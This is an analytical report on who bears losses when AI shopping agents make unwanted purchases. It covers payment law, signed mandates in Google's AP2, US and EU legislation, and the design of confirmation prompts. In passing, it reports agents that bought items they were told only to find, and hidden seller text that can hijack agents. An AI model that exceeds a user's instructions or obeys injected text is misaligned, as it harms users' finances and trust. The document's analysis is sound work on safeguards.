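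| UK card | Yes, if the order was within the agreed consent | The user, or the payment provider if the order was outside the consent |
| Stablecoin, without card protections | No comparable test | The user |

### Who could best have prevented the loss

Existing payment law mostly wasn't written for cases where a user's own agent makes a poor choice. A common principle in the economics of law is that whoever could have prevented a loss most cheaply should bear it, since that gives them a reason to prevent it. For the toner, the loss is perhaps the $60 difference between the order's price and the usual price, because the user needed a cartridge anyway.

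The user could have named the exact model, set a limit of $70 or asked to approve any new seller. Only the user knew about the spare cartridge in the drawer. If somebody else paid for every disappointing purchase, users would have less reason to give clear instructions and more reason to call a change of mind an error. But precautions like these are easy only for a user who foresees that the cartridge might be out of stock, that the agent might then upgrade the delivery, and that a $150 limit would allow both.

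The provider can spot such problems more easily because it chose how the agent ranks sellers and when it accepts a substitute, and it can see the same mistake across thousands of orders. FBT Gibbons lists control over these design choices first among the factors it expects to decide who bears a loss, and thinks courts will give that control more weight than a disclaimer. A provider that explains its settings clearly and lets users adjust them would be in a stronger position than one that encourages broad permissions and disclaims responsibility for the results.

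To use invented figures, suppose an agent places 10,000 household orders a month and 100 of them are unwanted, at a cost of $60 each. The provider could ask for confirmation whenever the seller is new and the price is at least 50% above the usual one. If this produced 400 requests and prevented 80 of the unwanted orders, it would save $4,800. At 20 seconds a request, it would take users a little over two hours in total. A provider that had to refund unwanted orders would probably add this check. If users bear the loss, the provider saves nothing by adding it and may lose sales. Each affected user has lost only $60 and may never find out that the agent had a cheaper option. A check that asked too often would encourage users to approve requests out of habit.

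Regulators have some sympathy for this view. At the banking conference covered by PYMNTS, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That principle works well for the $160 order, but it may not cover the $122 order, since the provider would say that the agent followed its instructions and stayed within the limit.

Making the provider liable for every unwanted purchase would also go too far. A provider can't know about a spare cartridge that appears in no record, and it can't easily tell an honest complaint from a dishonest one. It might ask for approval so often that the agent became pointless, or refuse to buy anything the user hadn't named exactly. A narrower rule could make the provider pay for choices from its own defaults, such as the overnight delivery, and leave the user with risks they had knowingly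 accepted.

The merchant usually has the least to do with the mistake. It received a valid order and had no way of knowing that this customer normally pays $62. Chargebacks that put the loss on the merchant therefore do little to make agents choose better, and may lead small shops to turn agents away. The case for charging the merchant is stronger if it had a warning, such as a signed mandate with a lower limit, or if it steered the agent with hidden text. FBT Gibbons expects it to matter how reasonably a merchant relied on the order, as well as whether it did. A merchant can also reduce the damage at little cost by letting customers cancel before the order ships.

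Issuers know even less about the order. They could hold an unusual payment until the user responds, but a $122 charge from an office supplies store isn't unusual. The better argument for making issuers pay is that they can spread small losses over millions of customers and put pressure on the other parties. They already handle the first complaint, and FBT Gibbons expects them to demand clearer confirmations and better records from providers if disputes become expensive. Consumer confidence matters too. Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association attributes the mass adoption of electronic payments to clear rules that people could trust, although the Association isn't calling for immediate new regulation.

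The provider can probably prevent an order like the toner at the lowest cost, yet the table doesn't list it as a likely payer. Payment law deals mainly with the user, the bank and the merchant. A user who loses a dispute with the bank can still bring a claim against the provider for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority the user gave it, and Goodwin notes that compliance with a card network's rules doesn't prevent such a claim. The result would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist, but hardly anyone would sue over $60. FBT Gibbons suggests that some providers may instead cover their agents' errors up to a fixed amount to win users' trust.

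## What a signed record of the user's limits can prove

A user who blames a provider for an unwanted order needs evidence of what the user allowed, and so does a merchant or bank that doesn't want the payment reversed. A signed mandate is stronger evidence than a company's own log, because other companies can check the mandate themselves, while the company could have altered its log. In September 2025, Google announced an open system of mandates called the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins.

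Mandates rely on digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular document, and that others can check with a matching public key. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if even one character of the document changes.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds products, builds the order and carries out the purchase. The merchant provides the checkout and is responsible for stock and prices. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment method, and the merchant's payment processor handles the charge. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are about to approve and gets their consent. One company can fill several of these roles.

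AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from hijacking an AI model, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface isn't allowed to use a language model, and the other companies must run their checks in ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same order.

Two mandates record the user's approval. The checkout mandate tells the merchant what the agent may buy. The payment mandate gives the amount and the means of payment to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. This division protects the buyer's privacy, because the toner seller doesn't need to learn that the buyer would pay up to $150 unless the seller processes its own payments.

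Either mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorises one exact purchase, while an open mandate lets the agent choose within stated limits. A user who is present at checkout approves closed mandates for the order on the screen. A user who will be away approves open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs closed mandates for the order it chooses. The other companies then compare the closed mandates with the open ones.

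### The toner order as an open mandate

Suppose the user asks for the usual toner, sets the $150 limit and goes out for the day. The agent takes "the usual toner" to mean the usual cartridge or a compatible one. The user didn't mention a seller, so the agent doesn't restrict sellers. The table shows the resulting limits, using AP2's constraint types.

| Constraint | Limit in the open mandates | The $122 order |
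|---|---|---|
| `checkout.line_items` | One cartridge, either the usual model or a named substitute | One substitute, so it passes |
| `checkout.allowed_merchants` | Left out, since constraints are optional | Any seller passes |
| `payment.amount_range` | At most 15000 US cents | 12200 cents, so it passes |
| `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | The user's credit card | The same card, so it passes |

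A fifth constraint, `payment.reference`, contains a hash of the open checkout mandate and so ties the payment limits to the shopping limits. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The trusted surface displays the limits. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the open mandates. These include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The user leaves. The agent finds the new seller and fills a cart with the $88 substitute and $34 overnight delivery. The seller signs the checkout, which commits it to those terms.
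3. The agent creates closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the seller's checkout, so neither works for a different order.
4. The credential provider checks the signatures, the card and the amount. As $122 is less than $150, it releases a payment token for the order.
5. The seller checks that the checkout hasn't changed and that the cartridge is on the list of acceptable items.
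6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout and charges the card. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

The order passes every check, and no company has made a mistake in its part of the process, but the user still didn't want it.

A narrower mandate would have helped. If the agent had listed only the usual cartridge, the seller would have had to reject the substitute, and if it had listed only the usual store, the new seller would have had to turn the order down. With both restrictions, the agent could still have bought the usual cartridge with overnight delivery for $96. AP2 has no standard constraint for delivery speed or charges, so the user would have needed a lower price limit, such as $70, to prevent this.

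How a store lays out its checkout may determine whether the item check catches the delivery charge. AP2's sample order lists delivery terms separately from the items, so the check ignores them. If a store listed overnight delivery as an item, the order would apparently fail, because every item has to match one on the list.

The list of acceptable items also has no order of preference, so the user can allow the substitute but can't specify that it's only for when the usual cartridge has sold out. For privacy, the agent must show the seller only the parts of the mandate that this order requires. The seller would therefore see that the substitute was acceptable but might never learn that the user preferred something else.

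Developers can add their own constraints if they define a name, a data format and a way to check each one. A maximum delivery charge would be easy to add, but a rule about sensible replacements would not. New constraints also take time to become useful, because a seller whose software doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed, and the agent may then have to ask the user to approve the order.

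### What happens before anyone signs

The agent works out what the user wants and then drafts the mandates. AP2 places the details of how the agent does this "outside of the scope of this specification". The signature therefore proves that the user approved certain limits, but not that those limits express what the user wants. Much of the meaning lost in turning an instruction into a permission is lost before the trusted surface displays anything.

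AP2's documentation presents signed mandates as its answer to agents that "hallucinate" and buy the wrong thing. Mandates work well when the agent errs after the user signs, because an order based on an invented product or a misread price will often break one of the limits and be rejected. But if the agent misunderstood "usual" while drafting the mandate, the signature makes the error harder to dispute, because the user has formally approved the substitute.

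In a report on agent purchases, Mastercard calls translating "delegated intent into enforceable constraints" the decisive challenge. AP2 enforces the constraints but leaves the translation to each provider.

How much the signature proves also depends on whose key produced it. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the user holds a digital credential from an outside issuer that the merchant and the payment companies trust. AP2's worked example uses a type of card credential named after EMVCo, the standards body that the large card networks own. In the other, the user needs no credential. The agent's provider shows the limits in its own app, gets the user's consent and signs with its own key.

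A provider-signed mandate is the provider's statement that the user agreed. The provider must keep the key out of the agent's reach, so a hijacked agent shouldn't be able to sign for the user. But suppose the toner buyer complains that the app showed "printer toner, up to $150" and never mentioned a substitute. The provider's signature can't settle what the user saw, because the provider designed that screen and has an interest in the outcome.

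Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, differs mainly in where the chain of signatures begins. According to the Legal Context Protocol, an independent summary of such systems, the card issuer first signs a credential that ties the user's identity to the card, and the user then signs the limits. An issuer that later handles a dispute can trace the record back to its own signature without relying on the provider's word.

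Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the coordination layer, which defines how companies create and share a user's intent, and Verifiable Intent as the evidence layer, which defines how they prove it. The record contains less than the word "intent" suggests. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification, is meant to provide evidence that the agent's actions stayed within the scope the person delegated. The toner buyer's $122 order did stay within that scope, so better evidence of the scope wouldn't help the buyer.

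### What written limits are good for

Defenders of mandates can reply that the user sees the limits before anything happens, on a screen that the agent doesn't control. A buyer who reads "usual cartridge or compatible substitute, any seller, up to $150" has a fair chance to object. AP2 also requires the agent to repeat its understanding of the task to a user who will be away. A user is more likely to read carefully when there is one request at the start, covering the whole task, than when it is the fortieth request in an afternoon.

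This is an advantage, but the screen shows only what the mandate contains, so a user can easily overlook a missing limit. The toner buyer's screen would show nothing about delivery unless the provider chose to add a line such as "delivery: any speed, any price". A user who approves similar mandates every week may also stop reading them.

Limits also cap the damage. According to AP2's documentation, the constraints keep the worst possible result "strictly bounded" even when an agent chooses badly. On the toner purchase, the user can lose at most $150, whether the agent misjudged the user's wishes or obeyed hidden text on a seller's page. That protection is valuable to someone who would otherwise give an agent a card with a $5,000 credit limit.

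The bound is less strict than it sounds, though. AP2 forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second order unless the first one was rejected, but software on the agent's side does much of the enforcing. The payment companies can reject duplicate orders but don't have to. If they didn't, a faulty agent might place two orders for up to $300 in total.

Repeat purchases loosen the bound further. AP2 lets a user approve a payment mandate for several purchases, with a total budget. A user who approved four toner orders a year with a $600 budget might expect to spend $248, but four orders like the $122 one would cost $488 and still be within the budget.

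Another argument for written limits is that they narrow disputes. If an agent tries to spend $160 when the limit is $150, the credential provider refuses to release the payment, so there is nothing to dispute. If a user falsely denies having authorised any purchase, the merchant can produce the mandate. If the seller ships a different cartridge from the one ordered, the checkout it signed shows which one it agreed to sell.

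The parties can still dispute whether the user wanted a permitted order, and the mandate probably helps the merchant and the issuer more than the user in that dispute. Both can point out that the user approved a list with the substitute on it. The mandate also doesn't record the offers the agent passed over. If another store had the usual cartridge for $70, evidence of that would be in the provider's log, if anywhere.

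### From a description to a list of limits

Version 0.1 of AP2 recorded more of what the user had said. It used a cart mandate for users present at checkout and an intent mandate for those who were away. The intent mandate could list products or categories and had an expiry time. It also contained a "prompt playback", the agent's statement, in ordinary language, of how it understood the request. The user signed this statement, and the merchant received it.

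The merchant then had to judge whether it could meet the request. In one example, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. The merchant finds three kinds of seat that might fit and can't tell which the user would prefer. It can ask for the user to come back and choose, or sell the cheapest tickets that qualify. Version 0.1 expected merchants to weigh the risk of losing the sale against the risk of returns and unhappy customers.

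Version 0.2 merges the cart and intent mandates into the checkout mandate, which can be closed or open. This version also replaces the description with constraints that ordinary code can check. A merchant no longer has to interpret "close to the main stage" and learns less about the customer. But the agent now has to interpret the phrase instead, by turning it into a list of acceptable tickets before the user leaves.

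The change could matter to the toner buyer. A version 0.1 record might have contained the sentence "reorder the usual printer toner, spending no more than $150". A bank could have compared this with the order and decided the substitute was the wrong item. Under version 0.2, the mandates have no field for the original wording, and the bank would find the substitute on the list of acceptable items.

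The older record, version 0.1, also had weaknesses. Its description was the agent's paraphrase, so an agent that misunderstood the user could have written "reorder a compatible cartridge". Two people at the bank might also have read it differently. Still, the record kept some evidence of the gap between the request and the limits, and the best solution may be to keep both.

Version 0.1 also included a guide to common disputes, with two examples of an agent picking the wrong item. In one, the agent chooses blue shoes instead of red, but the user approves the cart. In the other, the agent buys something that violates the user's signed mandate. The toner order fits neither example, because the user never saw the cart and the agent broke no limit.

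### Records in different hands

Even when the set of mandates is complete, different parties may hold different parts of it. When a purchase is disputed, the issuer may have the payment mandate, which contains the amount and the payee. The checkout mandate, which describes the cartridge, may be available only to the merchant and the shopping agent. AP2 uses hashes to prove that the two mandates belong together, but it doesn't yet provide a way to retrieve the checkout mandate automatically. It also doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records or how banks should use them in disputes.

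The problem is worse without mandates. Luitel (2026) argues in the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that each company in an agent's purchase can verify only the part it sees. If a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway, the retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show a charge. All three sets of records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

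Luitel traces this to standing permissions. The user may have connected the agent to the store weeks earlier, and the store still accepts that connection as permission to check out. The provider never passes on the user's instruction not to buy.

Under Luitel's proposal, the provider keeps the user's original words and turns them into limits that other companies can enforce. The user approves the limits, and the provider signs a record that ties them to the account, the agent and the task. Every request the agent makes for that task includes a random reference number, so that investigators can match the companies' records. The retailer checks the limits before it accepts an order. It would block the shirt order because the task didn't include buying.

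This would also have prevented Fowler's egg purchase, in which the agent turned a search into an order. It would help the toner buyer less, since their limits allowed a purchase. But Luitel's scheme keeps the original request alongside the limits, which version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't require. An investigator could see that the user asked for "the usual toner" and that the agent widened this to include a substitute. That would be some evidence that the agent misread the request, though not proof, since the user might have wanted a substitute.

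All of these systems work only if stores take part, because a store has to ask for a mandate before it can check one. In Forter's count, most agent orders still come through stores' ordinary pages.

### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill would require some of these records. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026. He is its only listed sponsor, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the bill as pending there and expects it to change.

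The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner's office released in June, would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms. In return, agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, and their agents would owe duties to users. Agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request. They would also have to take the care an ordinarily prudent person would take, and could not benefit themselves at the user's expense.

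The draft's most important duty for the toner buyer is that an agent must not act in a way that is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". AP2 checks only whether an order fits the approved limits, and the $122 order does. Under the draft, the buyer could concede this and still argue that someone who asks for the usual cartridge reasonably expects to get it, or at least not to pay $34 for speed they never requested.

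A provider couldn't escape the duty through its terms of service, because the draft rules out waivers by contract or "any form of user consent". A signed mandate would presumably still be evidence of what the user expected. A provider could argue that someone who approved a $150 limit and a list that included a substitute had no reason to be surprised. But it couldn't treat the signature as permission to ignore the user's expectations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's account, the introduced bill includes the same duties on records, instructions and expectations, and users can't waive them.

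The bill would still do little for this buyer. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so it wouldn't cover a small toner shop unless the shop sold through a large marketplace. The Commission would enforce the duties. The draft holds a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents, and one disappointing order wouldn't establish that.

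Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't settle when an agent's purchase binds the user or who bears the loss when an agent gets something wrong. The firm's example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. The bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and shop as if they were the user. It assumes agents will use a separate access point that platforms build for them.

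The draft would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, address proof of delegation. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, NIST would have to identify open protocols, or write model standards if none existed. These would cover limited-scope permissions that users can withdraw, ways to verify an agent's identity, and records that others can audit.

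AP2 already does some of this, so it could be a candidate, but it is weaker on withdrawal. The draft bill calls for a standard that would communicate a withdrawal immediately. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and shopping agents are supposed to let users manage active mandates. But a user who finds a spare cartridge an hour after giving the agent its task would depend on the provider's app to stop the order in time.

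Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. Even if an agent kept perfect records of the shirt purchase, it might be impossible to match them to the retailer's and payment service's records. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that the bill's technical prerequisites aren't in place yet.

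NIST has begun work on agents' identity and permissions, but it hasn't yet covered agents that shop for customers. According to Luitel, a concept paper NIST published in February 2026 starts with agents that operate inside organisations, where one employer can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. The paper leaves for later agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's agent shopping at a store.

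## When the agent should have to ask

A signed record helps after a purchase has gone wrong, but a question at the right moment can prevent the purchase. However, questions take up the user's time and may delay an order the user wanted. Providers therefore have to decide which purchases an agent must ask about, what the user sees when it asks, and what happens if the user doesn't reply.

### Ways of asking

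An agent can ask before every purchase, or only when an order costs more than a set amount or falls outside a list of approved products and sellers. It can also ask the user to approve a plan before it starts shopping. Or it can buy without asking and give the user time to cancel. The table applies each design to the $122 toner order.

| Design | What happens with the toner order | How it can fail |
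|---|---|---|
| Approve every purchase | The agent asks, whatever the price | The user approves out of habit |
| Approve above a price | The agent asks if the threshold is $75, but not if it is $125 | Cheap but useless items get through |
| Approve outside a list | The agent asks, because the cartridge and the seller are both new | The usual cartridge with $34 delivery gets through |
| Approve a plan | The user agrees to "the usual cartridge or a substitute" before the agent has found either | The user doesn't foresee how the plan will turn out |
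| Buy first, allow cancellation | The user gets a message after the agent has paid | The user doesn't read it in time |

An approval threshold makes the agent ask before spending more than a set amount, whereas a spending limit blocks the purchase. The toner buyer's $150 limit allowed the $122 order. With a $75 approval threshold as well, the agent could still have bought the usual cartridge on its own but would have had to ask before placing that order. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* lists both controls, along with merchant restrictions, among those Visa and OpenAI announced for users in June 2026.

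Thresholds and lists only work if somebody chooses them well, and users may not be good at this. In Yan's study of people supervising an agent through a simulated day, another group wrote their own policies about which consequences to allow. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, these policies blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A provider could suggest rules based on past orders, so users don't have to think of them.

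Claude Code's users objected to plans far more often than to single actions, which is a reason for agents to ask about the plan. A plan for the toner might be to buy the usual cartridge from the usual store with standard delivery and, if it has sold out, a compatible one for up to $75. The user can correct all of this in one reading. But most plans will leave something out, so it helps if the agent also asks when it finds that the cartridge has sold out, before it chooses a substitute. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmation at points within a task to the usual single confirmation at the end. A question in the middle gives people more than a yes or no to choose from, though their preference doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes this way.

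Confirmation and cancellation differ most when the user doesn't respond. Suppose that 5% of an agent's orders are unwanted and that each of these costs the user $60. If the user ignores every message, an agent that buys unless told otherwise costs them an average of $3 per order. An agent that waits for approval avoids this loss but delays the 95% of orders that the user did want. Waiting is better only if avoiding a delay is worth less than about $3.16 to the user. It might be worth more than that to someone who has a form due tomorrow, but nothing to someone who has a spare cartridge.

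A right to cancel usually depends on the seller. A provider could get a similar effect by holding each order for an hour before sending it to the store, although the price or the stock might change in the meantime.

### A rule of thumb

Whether a question is worth asking depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the purchase is unwanted, *d* the chance that the user notices this when asked, *L* the loss that a refusal would avoid, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. The agent's question costs *c* every time, but it saves *L* only if the purchase is unwanted and the user notices. On average, asking pays when

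*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

For the toner order, *L* is $60, the difference between $122 and the usual $62. Let *p* be 5% and *c* be $1. If the user notices half of all unwanted purchases, a question saves $1.50 on average and is worth asking. If the user notices only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, it saves about $0.41 and isn't worth asking. Asking breaks even when the user notices one in three unwanted purchases.

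The next table uses the same *p* and *c*. The 60% rate comes from Yan's study, where people who had to approve every action refused that share of the overreaching ones. The 5% rate comes from Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests.

| Share of unwanted purchases the user notices | Average saving from asking when *L* is $60 | Smallest loss worth asking about |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.80 | $33 |
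| 50% | $1.50 | $40 |
| 13.6% | $0.41 | $147 |
| 5% | $0.15 | $400 |

The rule shouldn't be taken literally, because it would then give the least protection to the users who pay the least attention. If users aren't reading the agent's requests, the provider should make the requests clearer or set tighter limits on the agent, since neither asking nor staying silent will help those users much.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed cost of an interruption. A dollar is about two minutes of somebody's time at $30 an hour, which seems fair if they have to stop what they are doing and check whether a substitute fits their printer. If they can answer in 20 seconds, the cost falls to 17 cents and asking is worthwhile even at a detection rate of 13.6%. Asking is worth less if the seller takes the cartridge back free of charge. The user then loses only the $34 delivery charge, and the value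 of the question falls from $1.50 to 85 cents, which is less than the assumed $1 cost.

The most useful quantity to know is probably *p*, the chance that an order is unwanted, because it varies so much between orders. The usual cartridge at the usual price is very unlikely to be unwanted. For a substitute from a new seller at nearly twice the price, *p* might be 50%, and asking first would then save $4.08 on average, even if the user notices only 13.6% of unwanted purchases.

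An agent can't reliably estimate this chance itself, because if it has misunderstood "usual", it will also treat the order as fine. But ordinary code can check whether the seller is new, whether the product has changed and how the total compares with the last order. All three checks would flag the toner order.

The formula ignores the fact that users will sometimes refuse a purchase they would have been happy with, and that a $60 loss matters far more to some households than to others. It also treats *d* as fixed, though the number of questions may change it.

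### Whether asking about everything protects the user

Suppose a household's agent places 100 orders a year, 5 of them unwanted. Code can detect that 10 of the orders are unusual, for example because the seller is new. Those 10 include 3 of the unwanted orders, and the other 2 are among the 90 routine orders. As before, each unwanted order costs $60 and each question costs $1. Suppose also that the user notices half of the unwanted orders if the agent asks about only the 10 unusual ones, but 13.6% if it asks about all 100.

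| | Ask about all 100 orders | Ask about the 10 unusual orders |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted orders the user could refuse | 5 | 3 |
| Unwanted orders the user notices | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Loss avoided | $40.80 | $90 |
| Cost of interruptions | $100 | $10 |
| Net result | −$59.20 | +$80 |

Here the user answers a tenth as many questions and stops more than twice as many unwanted orders. Each needless question makes the user a little less likely to read the next one.

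Whether asking about every order catches more unwanted ones depends on how much the user's attention falls. It would catch more if the user still noticed over 30% of the unwanted orders. If attention didn't fall at all, it would catch 2.5 a year instead of 1.5. The 90 additional questions would then cost $90 and save only $60, but a user who dislikes surprises more than interruptions could reasonably choose to be asked.

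A hundred orders a year is about two a week, and people's attention probably wouldn't drop to 13.6% at that rate. So confirming every order probably protects someone who buys a few things a week through an agent, without taking much time. Constant confirmation is more likely to train people to click without reading when the agent handles dozens of small orders, or when it also asks for permission to read emails, open websites and fill in forms.

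An agent that restocks 33 household items could ask the user to approve the whole basket once a month. Combining the orders this way means fewer questions, but the user still has just as many choices to check. If they saw one total, they could easily miss an unnecessary $6 upgrade on one item. If the basket listed the items that had changed since last month first, the user could focus on the ones most likely to matter.

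### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI chose to ask about every purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on November 13, 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as the first wallet that both hides the user's card details from the agent and "requires a security check for every purchase". American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped to build it. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use it, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots.

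Once the user has registered a card, the agent can prepare an order but can't pay for it alone. The user first sees the items, the total cost and the card to be charged, then approves the payment with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the payment network issues a token only after this approval. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the store sees the real ones. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

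The Wallet's confirmation is much stronger than the one that failed when Operator bought Fowler's eggs with a card he had already saved, because an agent that doesn't ask has no token to pay with. It presumably doesn't protect cards the user has saved at a store, if the agent can log in there.

The toner buyer would see the substitute and the $122 total before paying. If they remember that toner normally costs $62, they will probably refuse. If they approve it anyway, they are worse off than before, because there is now a record of their approval. OpenAI says the Wallet preserves the card's protections for eligible disputes, but Constantin's example is a defective item, not a working cartridge that the buyer approved with a fingerprint.

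A biometric check shows that the right person approved the payment, which helps against thieves and customers who falsely deny a purchase. It doesn't show that the person read the order. People unlock their phones with Face ID many times a day without thinking, and approving a purchase with a glance may soon become just as automatic. So may using a fingerprint, though it takes slightly more deliberate effort. OpenAI has published no figures on how often Wallet users refuse a purchase, and three weeks of data from a small group of subscribers would still be weak evidence about habit.

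*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes OpenAI as expecting users "to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time. Instead of approving each purchase, users would approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, product categories or time periods. Visa also seems keen to let agents shop and pay without human approval, judging by *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026).

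The three settings OpenAI names would not have stopped the toner order, which was under the limit, in the printer supplies category and presumably within any sensible period. OpenAI also mentions "enhanced safeguards", including biometric checks and clear records of authorisation, but these would confirm the user's limits, not the agent's choice. Under this plan, the Wallet, which now asks the user about every order, would no longer ask about any order within the limits. A middle option would be to ask about those orders only when they show a listed warning sign, such as a new seller or an unusual price.

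### What people want from a permission request

Programmers and other software practitioners who use coding agents have answered more permission requests than anyone else. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026, usually for 30 to 45 minutes, about how well they understood what agents did on their computers and how they responded to requests. The researchers stopped at 18 because the last two interviews raised no new themes. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, using questions based on the interviews, to see whether the patterns held more widely.

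Practitioners judged an agent's request by its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, and stricter about sensitive data, special privileges, destructive actions and anything outside the task they had set. Some set limits in advance, while others watched the agent work or reviewed the result afterwards. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

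Users could usually follow what they could see, such as changed files and logs, but were less sure about an agent's decisions and use of data behind the scenes. Shoppers likewise have difficulty knowing which offers an agent has rejected.

The study's main advice for the toner buyer is to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. Most shopping settings record only what the agent is allowed to do. When the agent asks for approval, it could show both by putting the user's original words, "the usual printer toner", next to the proposed order and marking the differences: another cartridge, another seller, and $34 for speed. The user would then compare the order with what they asked for, which is easier than judging whether $122 is reasonable.

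The researchers also want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. This matters in shopping because a buyer can refuse an order for many reasons. If the toner buyer refuses because of the delivery charge, the agent might come back with a different substitute. Separate buttons for rejecting the product, the seller and the delivery would solve this but make the screen busier.

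Another recommendation is to make it clearer which actions the user can reverse. For a purchase, the agent's request for approval could state the return deadline and which charges the seller won't refund.

This is all plausible, but it rests on what people said about their own behaviour, not on a trial of different designs. The interviewees came partly from the researchers' professional networks, half worked in Sweden, and none was asked about shopping. Their answers about risk and scope probably apply to purchases too. Their preference for more information might not, because someone buying toner has less patience for details than someone protecting a company's code.

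### Article 26 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU law may soon settle some of these design questions. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Article 26, which the law firm William Fry explains in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), covers software that makes contracts for consumers.

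The proposal calls such software an "automated system", meaning software that can decide and act in ways that legally affect its user, such as making a contract, without a person stepping in. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech trade press, that this definition doesn't depend on the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, so it may also cover simple tools that follow fixed rules. Software stays within the definition even if its user approves every purchase. The Commission was considering such tools before AI agents became common. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Commission's earlier review of consumer law covered household devices that reorder supplies such as printer ink.

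The duties fall on the business that offers the system to consumers, which may be an independent provider or a store with its own shopping assistant. When consumers first use the agent, they must actively choose one of three settings:

1. They confirm every contract the agent proposes.
2. They confirm only some contracts, according to criteria they set, such as a maximum price.
3. They confirm none, and the agent concludes contracts alone.

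Consumers can change the setting at any time. Dolejš adds that the business must provide clear and accessible controls and confirm the choice on a durable medium, normally something like an email the consumer can keep. When the agent asks for approval, it must first show the main facts about the contract, including the price and the merchant's identity. According to Legal 500, the proposal's recitals, which explain its aims, state that consumers keep their rights even if they let the agent act entirely alone.

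A toner buyer in Dublin who chose the first setting would have to approve the equivalent of the $122 order, while one who chose the second, with a maximum of $150, would only learn of it later. The second setting relies on rules that consumers write themselves, the approach that did worst in Yan's study. Consumers also choose at first use, when they know least about how the agent behaves. Article 26 lets consumers decide how often the agent asks, which is valuable, but it doesn't require the agent to ask when an order looks unlike what they requested.

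It does require the agent to ask in one situation. Under Article 26(4)(b), if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever setting the consumer chose. The recitals give sponsored suggestions as an example. If the new toner seller had paid the provider a commission, even a buyer who had switched off all confirmations would have had to approve the order.

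Under the rule of thumb, a commission is a sensible trigger for asking because it raises the chance that the order is unwanted. American agency law has a comparable duty of loyalty but lets a principal consent in advance to fees on a whole type of transaction. Article 26 would require a new confirmation each time.

But if most merchants pay a fee, the agent would have to ask about most orders, and users would get used to the notice. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, sponsorship labels and a warning did not significantly change what people chose, so disclosure may do little for individual buyers. The clause could still work through its effect on providers, which William Fry describes as "making autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". A provider that wants to sell a fully independent agent would have to give up commissions.

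That would affect some companies much more than others. Muse would probably have to ask about nearly every purchase in the EU if Meta funds it through transaction fees as planned. Constantin reports that OpenAI isn't taking a cut of Wallet purchases for now, so it could keep its plan for unattended buying as long as it had no other conflict with the merchant. Its earlier Instant Checkout charged merchants a small fee on each purchase, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). Charging users a subscription instead would avoid the problem, but people who can't afford one would then get the agents that interrupt them most.

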